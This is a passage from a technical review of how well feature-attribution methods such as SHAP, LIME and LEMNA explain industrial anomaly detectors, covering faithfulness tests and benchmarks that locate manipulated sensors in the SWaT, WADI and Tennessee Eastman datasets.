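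The theorems leave some reliable options open. A gradient correctly describes the response to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the engineer can skip attribution and run the model on altered readings. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for the case where the engineer wants to know whether a feature has any effect within a range of width δ. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, an effect of size ε must show up over a stretch about 2ε/L wide. The chance that at least one of n random trials finds it is therefore

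1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that with ten features, a success rate above 90% would require roughly 20,000 trials.

How much this matters for an alarm depends on the engineer's question. Shapley values are at least designed for comparisons with a baseline, such as why the score is so much higher than on a normal day. The theorem applies to questions about the model near the present reading, such as whether the alarm would have stopped if the level had been 10 mm lower. Running the detector again with the lower level would answer that directly. Someone repairing a detector will often ask this second kind of question, for instance when deciding whether a small recalibration would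 have prevented a false alarm.

### Changing one sensor in a plant where sensors move together

An engineer who runs the detector on altered readings could reasonably investigate either a faulty gauge or a drop in the water level, but the two need different inputs. Lowering only the level reading represents a faulty gauge. Less water in the tank would also change the second gauge's reading, and perhaps the pump's state and the outflow.

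Attribution software usually makes this choice without telling the user. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out that both Kernel SHAP and LIME can run the model on inputs unlike any real data. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (Akhavan Rahnama and Boström, 2019) used a two-sample statistical test and found that LIME's variations differed significantly from the training data. In some cases, when the difference was larger, LIME's simple model fit the model it was meant to explain less well. The paper suggested drawing real training examples from near the observation instead.

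The problem is worse for anomaly detectors than for most models, because detectors are built to react to combinations that do not normally occur. Suppose the tank stands at 1 and both gauges are working, so the readings are (1, 1, 0) and the score is 0. If SHAP takes gauge 1's reading from a background day when the tank stood at 3, it runs the detector on (3, 1, 0), the combination that set off the alarm in the earlier example. The explanation of a normal reading then includes the detector's reaction to an anomaly that SHAP created.

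The attribution can still describe the model accurately, since the detector does compute 4 for that input. But the plant cannot produce such an input while its gauges work, and the detector, trained on normal data, had no examples from which to learn what to output there. Two detectors could agree on every state the plant can reach and still receive different attributions.

Keeping to realistic states causes a different distortion. Suppose a detector's score is simply the reading of gauge 1, and it ignores gauge 2. The tank normally averages 1, and both gauges now read 3. A conditional Shapley method, which estimates the average output given the readings already known, works with these values:

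| Readings known | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Gauge 1 only | 3 |
| Gauge 2 only | 3 |
| Both | 3 |

Knowing gauge 2's reading raises the expected score to 3 because the gauges normally agree. Each gauge therefore gets a Shapley value of 1, although the detector never uses gauge 2. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that conditional SHAP can give large scores to irrelevant features in this way. Filling in values independently would give gauge 1 the full 2 and gauge 2 nothing, which correctly reflects what the model uses. The independent version is better here for finding out what the detector computes, but a user who wants to know which instruments carry evidence of a high level might prefer the conditional one.

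Scoring correlated sensors as a group avoids having to divide the credit among them. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem relies on complex models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate linear scores for each feature can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for group scores. A group score for "tank level" would be safer than separate scores for two gauges, though it would not help a technician decide which gauge to replace.

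### BREAD's guarantee and the faults outside it

LIME did better than SHAP in some of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, which tested how the output responds near the observation. Zwetsloot's proof that BREAD is more faithful than LIME concerns a different task, finding the features that have moved away from normal.

*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) proves a related weakness of LIME, which it calls being "deviation-agnostic". Suppose a model predicts the water level f(z) from flow and pump readings z, and the level sensor reports y. To explain the gap, LIME fits

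f(z) − y ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ

to many variations of z. The reported level y is the same for every variation, so it only changes the constant β₀. The attributions βⱼ are therefore identical whether the model predicted 640 mm and the sensor reported 641 mm, or the model predicted 640 mm and the sensor reported 700 mm. Using the squared gap instead would not help much. For small variations, it multiplies every coefficient by the same factor, so the order of the features by size stays the same.

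BREAD's guarantee holds when the anomaly is a mean shift. This usually means that the mean of the readings changes from μ to μ + d, where d is non-zero only for the affected features, while the spread and correlations of the readings stay the same. A miscalibrated gauge that reads 50 mm too high fits this assumption well.

Many real faults do not shift the mean of the faulty part's signal. A gauge stuck at the tank's average level keeps the same mean but no longer moves with the water. A sticking valve can make a flow swing widely around its usual average. Control systems also hide shifts. If a tank leaks and the controller runs the inlet pump longer to compensate, the average level may hardly change, while the average running time of the healthy pump increases.

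Zwetsloot uses "faithfulness" to mean how well the method detects the features that cause the anomaly. This is closer to localisation accuracy than to faithfulness to what the model computed. A diagnosis could correctly identify the shifted sensor even if something else triggered the detector's alarm. Such a diagnosis would help a technician repair the plant but could mislead an engineer trying to fix the detector.

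### Randomising the model's weights

Proofs cover classes of models, but engineers usually need to check an explanation of one trained detector. Several tests do this without any record of the physical cause.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced one of the best-known model tests. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, working back from the output layer, and recomputed the attributions at each step. If an attribution describes what the model learned, randomizing the weights should change it. Plain gradients passed this test, but guided backpropagation, a method that produces sharp outlines of objects, gave nearly the same picture after much of the network had been randomized.

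The test takes little compute to run on an autoencoder, but the result can be hard to interpret. If an autoencoder with random weights outputs values near zero, each feature's squared error is close to the square of its reading. The feature with the most extreme reading will then rank first, and it may also rank first for the trained model. In that case, the rankings could be similar simply because one sensor was far outside its usual range, and an ordinary limit on that sensor might have caught the anomaly.

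Passing the weight-randomisation test shows only that the attributions depend on the model's weights. A program that computed attributions for the wrong output would also pass, because randomising the weights would change those attributions too.

### Deleting the features that rank highest

Deletion tests check whether the highest-ranked features affect the model's output. The tester replaces them with neutral values and measures how much the output changes. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2020) used this test when comparing six explanation methods on models that detect malware and software vulnerabilities. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, both white-box methods, did best overall, and the paper recommends white-box methods where the model's internals are available.

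In 2024, Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, ran a version of the test on an industrial process. They simulated a mill in which four stands of rollers thin a steel strip, and recorded 42 variables, including forces, speeds and motor currents. About 3% of the 20,000 samples were anomalous. They trained eight detectors and explained them with SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals (the smallest changes that would make the reading look normal). For each explanation, they replaced 20 randomly chosen features with baseline values, recorded the change in the anomaly score, and repeated this 100 times. Their measure of faithfulness was the correlation

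corr( Σ of φⱼ over the replaced features , f(x) − f(x with those features replaced) )

SHAP had the highest correlation for every detector. LIME did reasonably well on tree-based detectors but poorly on autoencoders, which were by far the best detectors.

This is useful evidence for SHAP, but the test favours it because Kernel SHAP fits its scores to nearly the same changes in output that the test measures. The altered inputs are also unrealistic. Physical equations tie the mill's forces, torques and speeds together, so replacing 20 of 42 variables at random produces combinations that could not occur in a real mill.

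SHAP also had the highest correlation for the Half-Space Trees detector, whose precision was 4%, meaning that about 96% of its alarms were false. A faithful explanation of such a detector accurately describes a bad rule. That might be what an engineer needs to repair the detector, but it is a poor guide to the state of the mill.

The replacement value can determine the result of the test. In the example of the two gauges, each attribution does best when the test replaces readings with that attribution's own baseline. The readings are (3, 1, 0), and the score is 4. If the replacement value is 0, deleting gauge 1 lowers the score to 1 and deleting gauge 2 raises it to 9, so an attribution passes if it ranks gauge 1 first. If the replacement value is 3, deleting gauge 1 changes nothing and deleting gauge 2 lowers the score to 0, so the opposite ranking passes.

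Unnatural replacement values can also make an unfaithful attribution look faithful by disrupting the model's output. If the tester replaces a pump's state with its average of 0.6, a classifier trained only on states of 0 and 1 may give an erratic output. A method that ranks the pump first then looks faithful, even if the pump's real state had little effect on the decision.

In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of an industrial sound detector by replacing the highlighted parts of the recording with the autoencoder's own reconstruction of them. The reconstruction should resemble normal sound more than silence or noise would. However, copying it into the input removes much of the reconstruction error almost automatically. A simple ranking by reconstruction error therefore has an advantage in this test,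 whether or not it shows which inputs led the model to its reconstruction.

DeepAID, a system that Han, Wang and colleagues presented in 2021 for explaining security detectors, searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts as normal and that differs from the anomaly in only a few features. It reports those features as the explanation. They measured fidelity by how often the detector accepted the anomaly as normal after these features were replaced, and stability by how similar the explanations were over repeated runs. DeepAID did better than general methods such as LIME and LEMNA. It would be expected to do well on fidelity, since it searches for replacements that change the detector's decision. High fidelity shows that these replacements would stop the alarm, but a different set might stop it too. For the readings (3, 1, 0), changing gauge 1's reading to 1 works as well as changing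 gauge 2's reading to 3.

Deletion tests are less necessary for some detectors because their scores are already divided by feature. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) gives ECOD and COPOD as examples, which report how far each reading lies in the tail of its own distribution. The paper's own detector, designed for tabular data, also has built-in explanations, which were more faithful than SHAP and LIME in the paper's tests. Built-in explanations don't have to approximate the model, but a detector that scores each reading separately would miss anomalies that show only in the combination of readings.

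### Repeating the explanation

The simplest check on a method that uses random samples is to run it several times and compare the results. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which includes fault detection in energy systems, repeats each LIME explanation ten times with different random seeds and measures how much the coefficients vary. If two sensors swap ranks from run to run, an operator should not rely on their order. More samples reduce this variation, but halving it takes about four times as many runs of the detector.

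The same framework measures LIME's fidelity with R², which shows how closely the fitted linear model follows the detector on the variations of the observation that LIME generates. It treats a high R² as a sign that the coefficients represent the detector well near the observation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared thousands of SHAP and LIME explanations of one model while changing how a single numerical feature was represented, such as by dividing its values into bands. LIME's attributions changed but its R² stayed essentially constant, so R² alone would not have revealed the change. The paper also measured how much the attributions varied between random seeds alone, which gives a baseline for judging whether any other change is real.

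Another form of stability concerns small changes in the readings. Jakubowski and colleagues created ten slightly altered copies of each anomaly and computed

max over copies x′ of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A low value means that similar readings get similar explanations. SHAP was the most stable method for most detectors, though not for the sparse autoencoder. Limiting LIME to ten features made it much less stable, possibly because a small change in a reading can replace one of the top ten features with another that has a nearly equal score.

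Stability alone is weak evidence that attributions are faithful, because a method that gave every alarm the same scores would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation should also change abruptly if the detector's behaviour does. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) applies this reasoning to plants and other systems whose data change over time. It treats stability as a useful diagnostic but not as sufficient evidence of faithfulness, because an explanation can consistently include the same features even when they have little influence on the output. If the relationship between the readings and the outcome changes and engineers retrain the detector, some of its attributions should change too. If none do, the detector may not have learned the new relationship.

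Random noise can make explanations unstable. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that someone who controls the model or its inputs can also make attributions misleading.

### Comparing several methods

When the correct attribution is unknown, a second method may not be a reliable check on the first. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often common methods chose the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same signs. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists interviewed for the study had no principled way of resolving the disagreements.

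Two attribution methods can disagree and both be correct. For the two gauges, LIME's scores of 4 and −4 describe the slope at the present readings, while the Shapley values of 4 and 0 describe the change from a tank standing at 1. An engineer needs to know this difference to choose the method that fits the problem, because there is no reason to prefer either if both are taken as measures of "importance".

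Agreement between methods can be just as misleading. With the baseline (1, 1, 0), both kinds of occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all gave gauge 1 a score of 4 and gauge 2 a score of 0. If the tank actually stands at 3 and gauge 2 is stuck at 1, all four methods have attributed the anomaly to the working gauge. Their results are not four independent pieces of evidence, because they share a baseline.

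### Testing on models with known workings

A stronger test uses data or a model in which the tester has decided beforehand what should matter. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated artificial time series in which only certain features at certain moments carried information about the correct class. They trained several kinds of neural network on these series and checked whether attribution methods identified the informative features and moments. In general, the methods could not do so reliably. Results improved when the researchers scored each moment first and then the features at that moment, instead of scoring everything at once.

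This matters for plant detectors because their inputs are also windows of many sensors. But the networks were classifiers, and even on artificial data a tester cannot be sure which clues a trained network uses. If two sensors carry the same information, the network may rely on either. An attribution that names the "wrong" one might be describing the network correctly. (Planting an error in the training data, so that the model learns a known bad rule, is another way to approach this problem.)

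Antwarg and colleagues tested their SHAP procedure on what they call a "perfect" autoencoder, built so that they knew the connections between features. The procedure explained the anomalies using the correct features. When they added features containing only noise to real data, their explanations relied on these less than LIME's did. Replacing the features their method selected also lowered the anomaly score more than replacing those selected by other methods.

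The result for the perfect autoencoder is the more convincing because it compares the explanation with the model's actual workings rather than with another estimate. It shows that the procedure can recover simple, known connections, but in a network trained on a plant's data, one connection may be spread across thousands of weights, and nobody knows the correct attributions. The noise test is narrower, because a method can correctly ignore a meaningless input and still divide the credit wrongly between two working gauges that measure the same tank.

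## Benchmarks in which the manipulated sensor is known

Experimenters who stage an attack know which sensor or actuator they manipulated, so they can measure localisation accuracy even though nobody knows the correct attributions for the detector. The first such tests were encouraging but small. Kravchik and Shabtai ranked SWaT's features by raw reconstruction error and, in eight of ten attacks, found the manipulated component among the top one to four features, depending on the attack. Hwang and Lee used SHAP on two attacks. Fung and colleagues, who describe both studies, then ran a much larger benchmark, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024.

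### The manipulations, the detectors and the methods

The benchmark has 156 manipulations, counting each component separately when an attack changed several at once. Of these, 43 come from 32 attacks in SWaT and 24 from 15 attacks in WADI. The other 89 come from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, to which Fung and colleagues added a module that overrides one sensor or actuator while the rest of the simulated plant reacts. They tried four sizes of manipulation on each component: two standard deviations below its normal average, and two, three and five above. Eleven of the 100 runs shut the simulated plant down and gave no data. The real attacks in SWaT and WADI vary far more in size, from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations.

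Three of the five detectors are neural networks that predict all the features together from the previous 50 readings. One is a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns in time, and the other two, a GRU and an LSTM, carry a memory from one reading to the next. The last two detectors, an autoregressive model (AR) and PASAD, treat each feature separately.

The eight attribution methods were occlusion, LIME, SHAP, LEMNA, saliency maps, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and expected gradients. Fung and colleagues narrowed these to three with a preliminary test. They fed a window of normal data to a network and treated its prediction as the true next reading, so that the error was zero. They then shifted one input by two standard deviations and checked how high each method ranked it. Saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA did best. For the CNN on SWaT, they ranked the shifted input 2.6,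 2.6 and 3.8 on average, while ranking by raw error put it 16th on average.

The preliminary test gave the three winners an advantage over raw error because it shifted only the inputs, not the reading that the detector checked. Raw error could therefore reflect the shift only through changes in the predictions. In a real attack, the false reading normally appears in both the inputs and the checked reading.

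### Rankings at the moment of the alarm

Fung and colleagues introduced AvgRank to compare results across plants of different sizes. For each manipulation, they divide the rank of the manipulated feature by the number of features, and they average the results. Suppose a method ranks the manipulated feature 1st, 2nd and 27th in three attacks on a plant with 51 features. Its average rank is 10, so its AvgRank is 10/51, or 0.196. A method that ranked the manipulated feature 10th every time would have the same AvgRank without ever ranking it first. Random rankings would score about 0.5.

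The next table shows how well raw error did when they computed the ranking at the first alarm during each attack.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated feature ranked first | In the top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% | 0.171 |

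Even with the CNN, the best detector on this measure, the manipulated feature had the largest error in only 40 of 103 cases. For every detector, at least a quarter of the manipulated features fell outside the top ten when ranked by error. The earlier figure of 80% within the top few does not hold for the larger set.

The GRU has the best AvgRank but detected the fewest manipulations. Those it detected may have been the more obvious ones, so its AvgRank doesn't show that its errors are the most informative.

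AR and PASAD did much worse. Fung and colleagues suggest this is because these detectors model each feature separately, and so readily flag other components that are only responding to the attack. The way detections were counted may also have contributed. An attack counted as detected if the error on any reading during it exceeded the threshold, which for these two detectors was the 99.5th percentile of errors on normal data. A ten-minute attack recorded every second would contain about three such readings by chance, even if the attack had no effect on the detector. Ranking the errors in a chance alarm could not be expected to identify the manipulated component.

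Raw error did better than the three general attribution methods at the moment of the alarm. For the CNN, AvgRank (lower is better) was 0.187 for raw error, 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for saliency maps. Raw error also came first for the other two networks.

### Why the timing matters

The attack on the analyser AIT504, number 10 in the benchmark's list, shows part of the reason for these poor results. The alarm came more than 100 seconds late, and an attribution method could examine any of three windows of 50 readings. A window that ends when the manipulation starts contains only normal data. One that ends at the alarm contains many of the plant's reactions to the manipulation. A window that begins with the manipulation seems the best choice, because it contains 50 false readings and relatively few of their consequences.

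To check this, Fung and colleagues sorted the manipulations by the delay before the alarm. The CNN's AvgRanks, with windows ending at the alarm, were as follows:

| Delay, in readings | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

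Early alarms did the most damage. About half of the alarms came within the first 50 readings, when some or all of the window predated the manipulation, and LEMNA was then not much better than a random ranking. Late alarms made SHAP and saliency maps less accurate, as the AIT504 attack would suggest, but raw error and LEMNA did very well on them. The AIT504 attack is therefore not typical of late alarms for every method. (The rows contain different manipulations, and the middle one has only ten, so small differences between them mean little.)

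When the window started at the same time as the manipulation, LEMNA's AvgRank fell from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM. SHAP and saliency maps also improved for every network. Raw error improved only for the CNN and got slightly worse for the GRU and LSTM.

An operator doesn't know when a manipulation began, so Fung and colleagues suggest using attributions after an incident, when an investigator can try different starting times on the plant's stored data. Their results also suggest that an operator could simply wait. When alarms in the first 50 readings are left out, LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN with windows ending at the alarm is 0.101, about as good as with a known starting time. The two figures cover different sets of attacks, but they suggest that having enough manipulated readings in the window matters more than knowing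 exactly when the manipulation began. Waiting less than a minute after an early alarm would provide enough readings, if the plant can safely wait.

Attributions also worked for manipulations that the detector had missed. When windows began at the manipulation, LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN was 0.106 for undetected manipulations and 0.112 for detected ones, compared with 0.334 and 0.164 for raw error. A manipulation can evidently leave a pattern that LEMNA picks up even when the total error stays below the threshold.

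This could help an engineer investigate a missed detection if something else has drawn attention to the right period. An attribution method will also produce a ranking for a normal window, and the benchmark did not test whether anyone could tell such a ranking from one produced for a missed detection.

### Sensors, actuators and slow changes

With the window beginning at the manipulation, the type of component made a large difference. These are the AvgRanks for the CNN.

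| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On-off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

Raw error was much better at finding manipulated sensors than manipulated actuators. The other methods almost immediately found continuous actuators, such as a valve that can be partly open, but did badly on pumps and valves with only two or a few states. Fung and colleagues think this is because the methods treat an on-off state as a continuous quantity.

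Some of the difference may come from the plants. The Tennessee Eastman process has valves that move continuously, while many of SWaT's valves and pumps are either on or off. Comparing continuous and on-off actuators therefore partly means comparing a simulated plant with real ones.

The same caution applies to attacks on several components at once. LEMNA's AvgRank for the CNN was 0.070 when one component was manipulated and 0.252 when several were, but every attack on several components took place in SWaT or WADI, and all 89 simulated manipulations involved only one.

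Larger manipulations were easier to attribute with every method. This limits the practical value of the good results, because an operator might notice a large change without help.

Most public attacks set a reading to a fixed false value. Fung and colleagues also tried two subtler changes on Tennessee Eastman sensors. One adds a fixed amount to the true reading, which keeps its natural fluctuations, and the other raises the reading gradually. Both reach the same false level as the fixed-value attack. The next table gives the results for the CNN at the time of detection, averaged over the five sensors for which every network detected every version.

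| Manipulation | Average delay before detection | Raw error | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 200 s | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Fixed amount added | 694 s | 0.140 | 0.423 |
| Gradual rise | 1,232 s | 0.147 | 0.551 |

Five sensors is a small sample, but the result is important because ordinary faults look more like the manipulations in the last two rows. A badly calibrated gauge adds a roughly fixed amount to the true level, and an ageing sensor drifts. On those manipulations, LEMNA, the best method in the main comparison, did about as well as a random ranking, while raw error remained useful.

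### Combining the methods

Because each method was weak in different cases, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. They rescaled the scores from raw error, saliency maps and LEMNA and added them up, giving the last two more weight for actuators:

sensor: s = s_raw + s_saliency + s_LEMNA

actuator: s = s_raw + β(s_saliency + s_LEMNA)

Suppose a level sensor's three scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and a pump's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The sensor ranks first when β = 1, with a total of 0.9 against 0.7, but the pump ranks first when β = 2.5, with a total of 1.6 against 1.5.

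The combination did better than each of its parts at most of the times tested, both with windows that began at the manipulation and with windows chosen from the alarm. It worked best with β = 2.5 and windows ending 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, which an operator could arrange in practice. They chose β using the same manipulations they used to score the combination, so the combination may do somewhat worse on new attacks. However, the best values of β for the different plants and timings all lay between 1.5 and 3.25, so the result doesn't seem to depend on an exact setting.

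### Do interactions between components help?

Later studies propose new methods and report better results, but they use different detectors, windows and measures, so their figures can be usefully compared only within each study.

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, argue that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA pay too little attention to interactions between sensors and actuators. Like LIME, their method adds random noise to the readings and fits a simple model to the detector's responses. The simple model is a factorisation machine (FM), which developers first used in recommendation systems:

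ŷ = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + Σ over pairs i < j of ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Each feature has its own weight wᵢ and a short list of numbers vᵢ. Multiplying two features' lists item by item and adding up the products gives the weight of their interaction. With lists of ten numbers, 51 features need 510 numbers to describe 1,275 pairs. Interaction weights might help with detectors like the two-gauge one, whose score contains the term −2x₁x₂, which a linear fit can't represent. A feature's attribution score combines its own weight with the weights of its interactions.

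They tested the method on an LSTM detector and averaged the scores over the 50 readings after each alarm. The table gives their SWaT results for the version that weights individual effects and interactions equally.

| Method | AvgRank, all attacks | AvgRank, attacks on several components | Manipulated feature first, attacks on several components |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM | 0.341 | 0.154 | 25% |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.189 | 10% |
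| LEMNA | 0.302 | 0.201 | 10% |
| LIME | 0.359 | 0.171 | 0% |

The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of about 20% over SHAP and LEMNA. This is the relative fall in AvgRank for multi-component attacks, only eight of which the detector caught. It moves the manipulated component up about two places among 51 features. The text also describes LIME as struggling with these attacks. LIME never ranked a manipulated feature first, but its AvgRank was better than SHAP's or LEMNA's, and the new method improved on it by only about 10%.

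Over all the SWaT attacks, SHAP and LEMNA had better AvgRanks than the new method. The new method did better than both on multi-component attacks, so it must have done worse on single-component ones. The abstract's claim of strong performance on single-component attacks therefore depends on the WADI results, which were mixed. On WADI, the new method's AvgRank was 0.122, against 0.117 for LEMNA and 0.154 for SHAP, but it ranked the manipulated feature first only 53% to 56% of the time, compared with about 70% for the other two.

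The paper's main example is an attack on two analysers, AIT402 and AIT502. The method found a strong interaction between them, but they also had two of the three highest individual weights, so those weights already pointed to the attacked analysers. The interaction also shows that the detector responded to the two together. That could help someone understand the detector, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

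Fung and colleagues found that combined attacks are harder to attribute. In SWaT alone, however, all four methods ranked the manipulated features higher in attacks on several components than in attacks overall. This evidence is indirect because Avdalović and colleagues used different timing, but it suggests that the simulated manipulations account for some of the difference that Fung and colleagues found.

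### Scoring each sensor as a group

ShaTS, which scores all of a sensor's readings together, did much better than ordinary SHAP in its own paper's test. Franco de la Peña and colleagues explained the 21 SWaT attacks that their detector caught, averaging the scores over each attack. According to the paper's text, ShaTS ranked a manipulated component first in 14 attacks and SHAP did so in 6, but the detailed table supports only 13 and 5. In the table, ShaTS was right in all five attacks where SHAP was right, and in eight others.

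When the readings were grouped by the plant's six treatment stages, ShaTS ranked an attacked stage first in 19 attacks, and SHAP did so in 8. Identifying only the stage can still help. In an attack on the valve MV303, ShaTS attributed the anomaly mostly to a different valve, MV301, but both are in the ultrafiltration stage, so a technician would have gone to the right part of the plant.

The two methods used the same detector and background data but different amounts of sampling. SHAP drew 3,428 combinations to estimate 690 scores, about five for each score, while ShaTS used 880 combinations for each of its 44 scores. Some of SHAP's errors may therefore be sampling noise. Grouping has the advantage of needing fewer scores, but the test doesn't show how SHAP would perform with more sampling.

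The detector also made localisation easier than it would be in most plants, because it was a classifier trained on labelled attacks. Franco de la Peña and colleagues divided the record into stretches of 1,000 seconds and took training data from the first part of each and test data from the last part, so parts of the same attack could appear in both. A classifier trained on false AIT504 readings can learn to rely on AIT504, whereas a detector trained only on normal data has no such examples to learn from.

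### Comparing with similar normal states

Mishra and colleagues provide the fairest test of ShaTS, because they compared it with Kernel SHAP and their own conditional method on five detectors trained only on normal data. One version of the conditional method finds similar normal windows with a variational autoencoder (VAE), and the other uses UMAP. They measured recall in the top three, which is the share of an attack's manipulated components that appear among the three highest-ranked features, averaged over the SWaT attacks. Random rankings would score about 0.06.

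| Detector | Kernel SHAP | ShaTS | Conditional, VAE | Conditional, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.055 | 0.393 | 0.537 | 0.481 |
| Autoencoder | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| LSTM | 0.041 | 0.407 | 0.490 | 0.462 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.046 | 0.462 | 0.555 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.092 | 0.475 | 0.564 | 0.518 |

Both versions of the conditional method beat ShaTS on every detector, and ShaTS beat Kernel SHAP by a wide margin. This consistency is more persuasive than any single figure, although all five rows are based on the same attacks.

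Kernel SHAP's results are suspiciously close to what random rankings would give, whereas SHAP did clearly better than random in the other benchmarks. Kernel SHAP may have had too few samples to estimate scores for all 2,550 inputs in each window. The comparison with ShaTS is more informative.

Mishra and colleagues also report results for each attack, which most studies do not. For the first detector in the table, the VAE version placed every manipulated component in the top three in 17 of 36 attacks, placed only some there in five, and scored zero in the remaining 14. Its average of 0.537 therefore mostly reflects attacks in which it found either all the manipulated components or none, and an operator looking at one ranking can't tell which has happened. The UMAP version also scored zero in 14 attacks, ten of them the same. Lengthening the list to ten components helps, but the VAE version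 still scores zero in at least five attacks and the UMAP version in nine.

Attack 19, on the analyser AIT504, is one of the zeros and seems to be the attack that triggered the late alarm in the NDSS benchmark. In attack 20, on the same analyser, the two versions gave AIT504 93% and nearly 100% of the total attribution. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS gave AIT504 91.7% for attack 19, but they explained a classifier trained on labelled attacks, so the difference could come entirely from the detector rather than from ShaTS.

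In some of the other attacks with zero recall, the method found the right component for part of the time. Mishra and colleagues also use a score that combines how early a manipulated component enters the top three with how much of the attack it stays there. Attack 36, on a level sensor, scores 0.716 despite having zero recall. An operator might have seen the sensor appear by watching the ranking during the attack, but would have missed it by reading only the overall ranking.

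Shorter windows gave better localisation. The VAE version's recall was 0.592 with windows of five readings, 0.537 with 50 and 0.287 with 200. But detecting a slow leak takes a longer window. Using a long window to detect an anomaly and a shorter one to explain it might help, but the detector would need to accept both lengths.

All the methods took about the same time. On SWaT, Mishra and colleagues measured 18.7 seconds per window for Kernel SHAP, 21.8 for ShaTS and about 22 for the conditional method. The developers of ShaTS, using shorter windows and different settings, found it faster than Kernel SHAP. A delay of 22 seconds is tolerable for a single alarm but too long to explain every reading as it arrives.

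They also tested the conditional method on records from a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, adding artificial spikes, shifts, noise, drift, saturation and dropouts to chosen sensors. They report that it consistently identified the altered sensors. This is easier than explaining a real attack, because the other sensors' records stay unchanged. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the controller responds to a false reading, which changes the rest of the plant.

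### An attribution without a detector

Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, take a different approach. They build a model of the plant that assigns a low "energy" E(x) to normal combinations of readings and a high energy to abnormal ones, with terms for single components and for connected pairs. The simplest of their attribution scores is the slope of the energy:

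Δᵢ = | ∂E(x)/∂xᵢ |

For an on-off component, they instead use the difference in energy between its two states. If we used the two-gauge detector's score as the energy, the readings (3, 1, 0) would give each gauge a score of 4, the same tie as with the conditional method.

The only baseline on SWaT is GNNExplainer, which explains graph neural networks. As more of the plant's variables are included, the share of cases in which the proposed method ranks a true cause first jumps from low to 100%, while GNNExplainer's share stays near zero. Over the same range, however, the method's area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks all the true causes, falls. Some decline is expected because the same few causes are harder to pick out among more variables. The method may therefore be good at finding one cause but less good at finding the rest.

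A jump straight to perfect precision would also be easier with a handful of attacks than with several dozen. Evangelatos and colleagues describe the correct answers as the components "affected" during each attack, which might include some that only reacted to it. More importantly, their scores explain the energy model, not an alarm from a separate detector. A technician could use them to help find a fault, but an engineer could not use them to learn why the plant's existing detector had gone wrong.

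### What a known culprit leaves out

All of these studies draw on the same few dozen SWaT attacks. With 36 attacks, each one moves the average by almost three percentage points, so the gap between 0.537 and 0.481 for the two versions of the conditional method amounts to two attacks. Researchers who choose window lengths, weights and numbers of neighbours based on results on these attacks are also fitting their methods to them. The later studies all include fewer manipulations than the NDSS benchmark, so they only partly change its conclusions. They give good reason to group a sensor's readings and compare them with similar normal states, but not to expect a reliable answer for every alarm.

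The attacks also differ from much of what goes wrong in a working plant. Experimenters staged them in testbeds, and Fung and colleagues point out that most are large changes to a fixed value. Worn pumps, drifting sensors and maintenance work are rarer in the data or absent from it.

In these benchmarks, the experimenters manipulate one or more of the detector's inputs, so the correct answer is always among the inputs being ranked. When the cause is not among the inputs, the method will still rank one of them first, and the benchmarks don't measure how misleading that would be. A smaller problem is that each manipulation is counted separately. If an attacker changes two components and a method ranks them first and second, only one counts as ranked first, although the method could not have done better.

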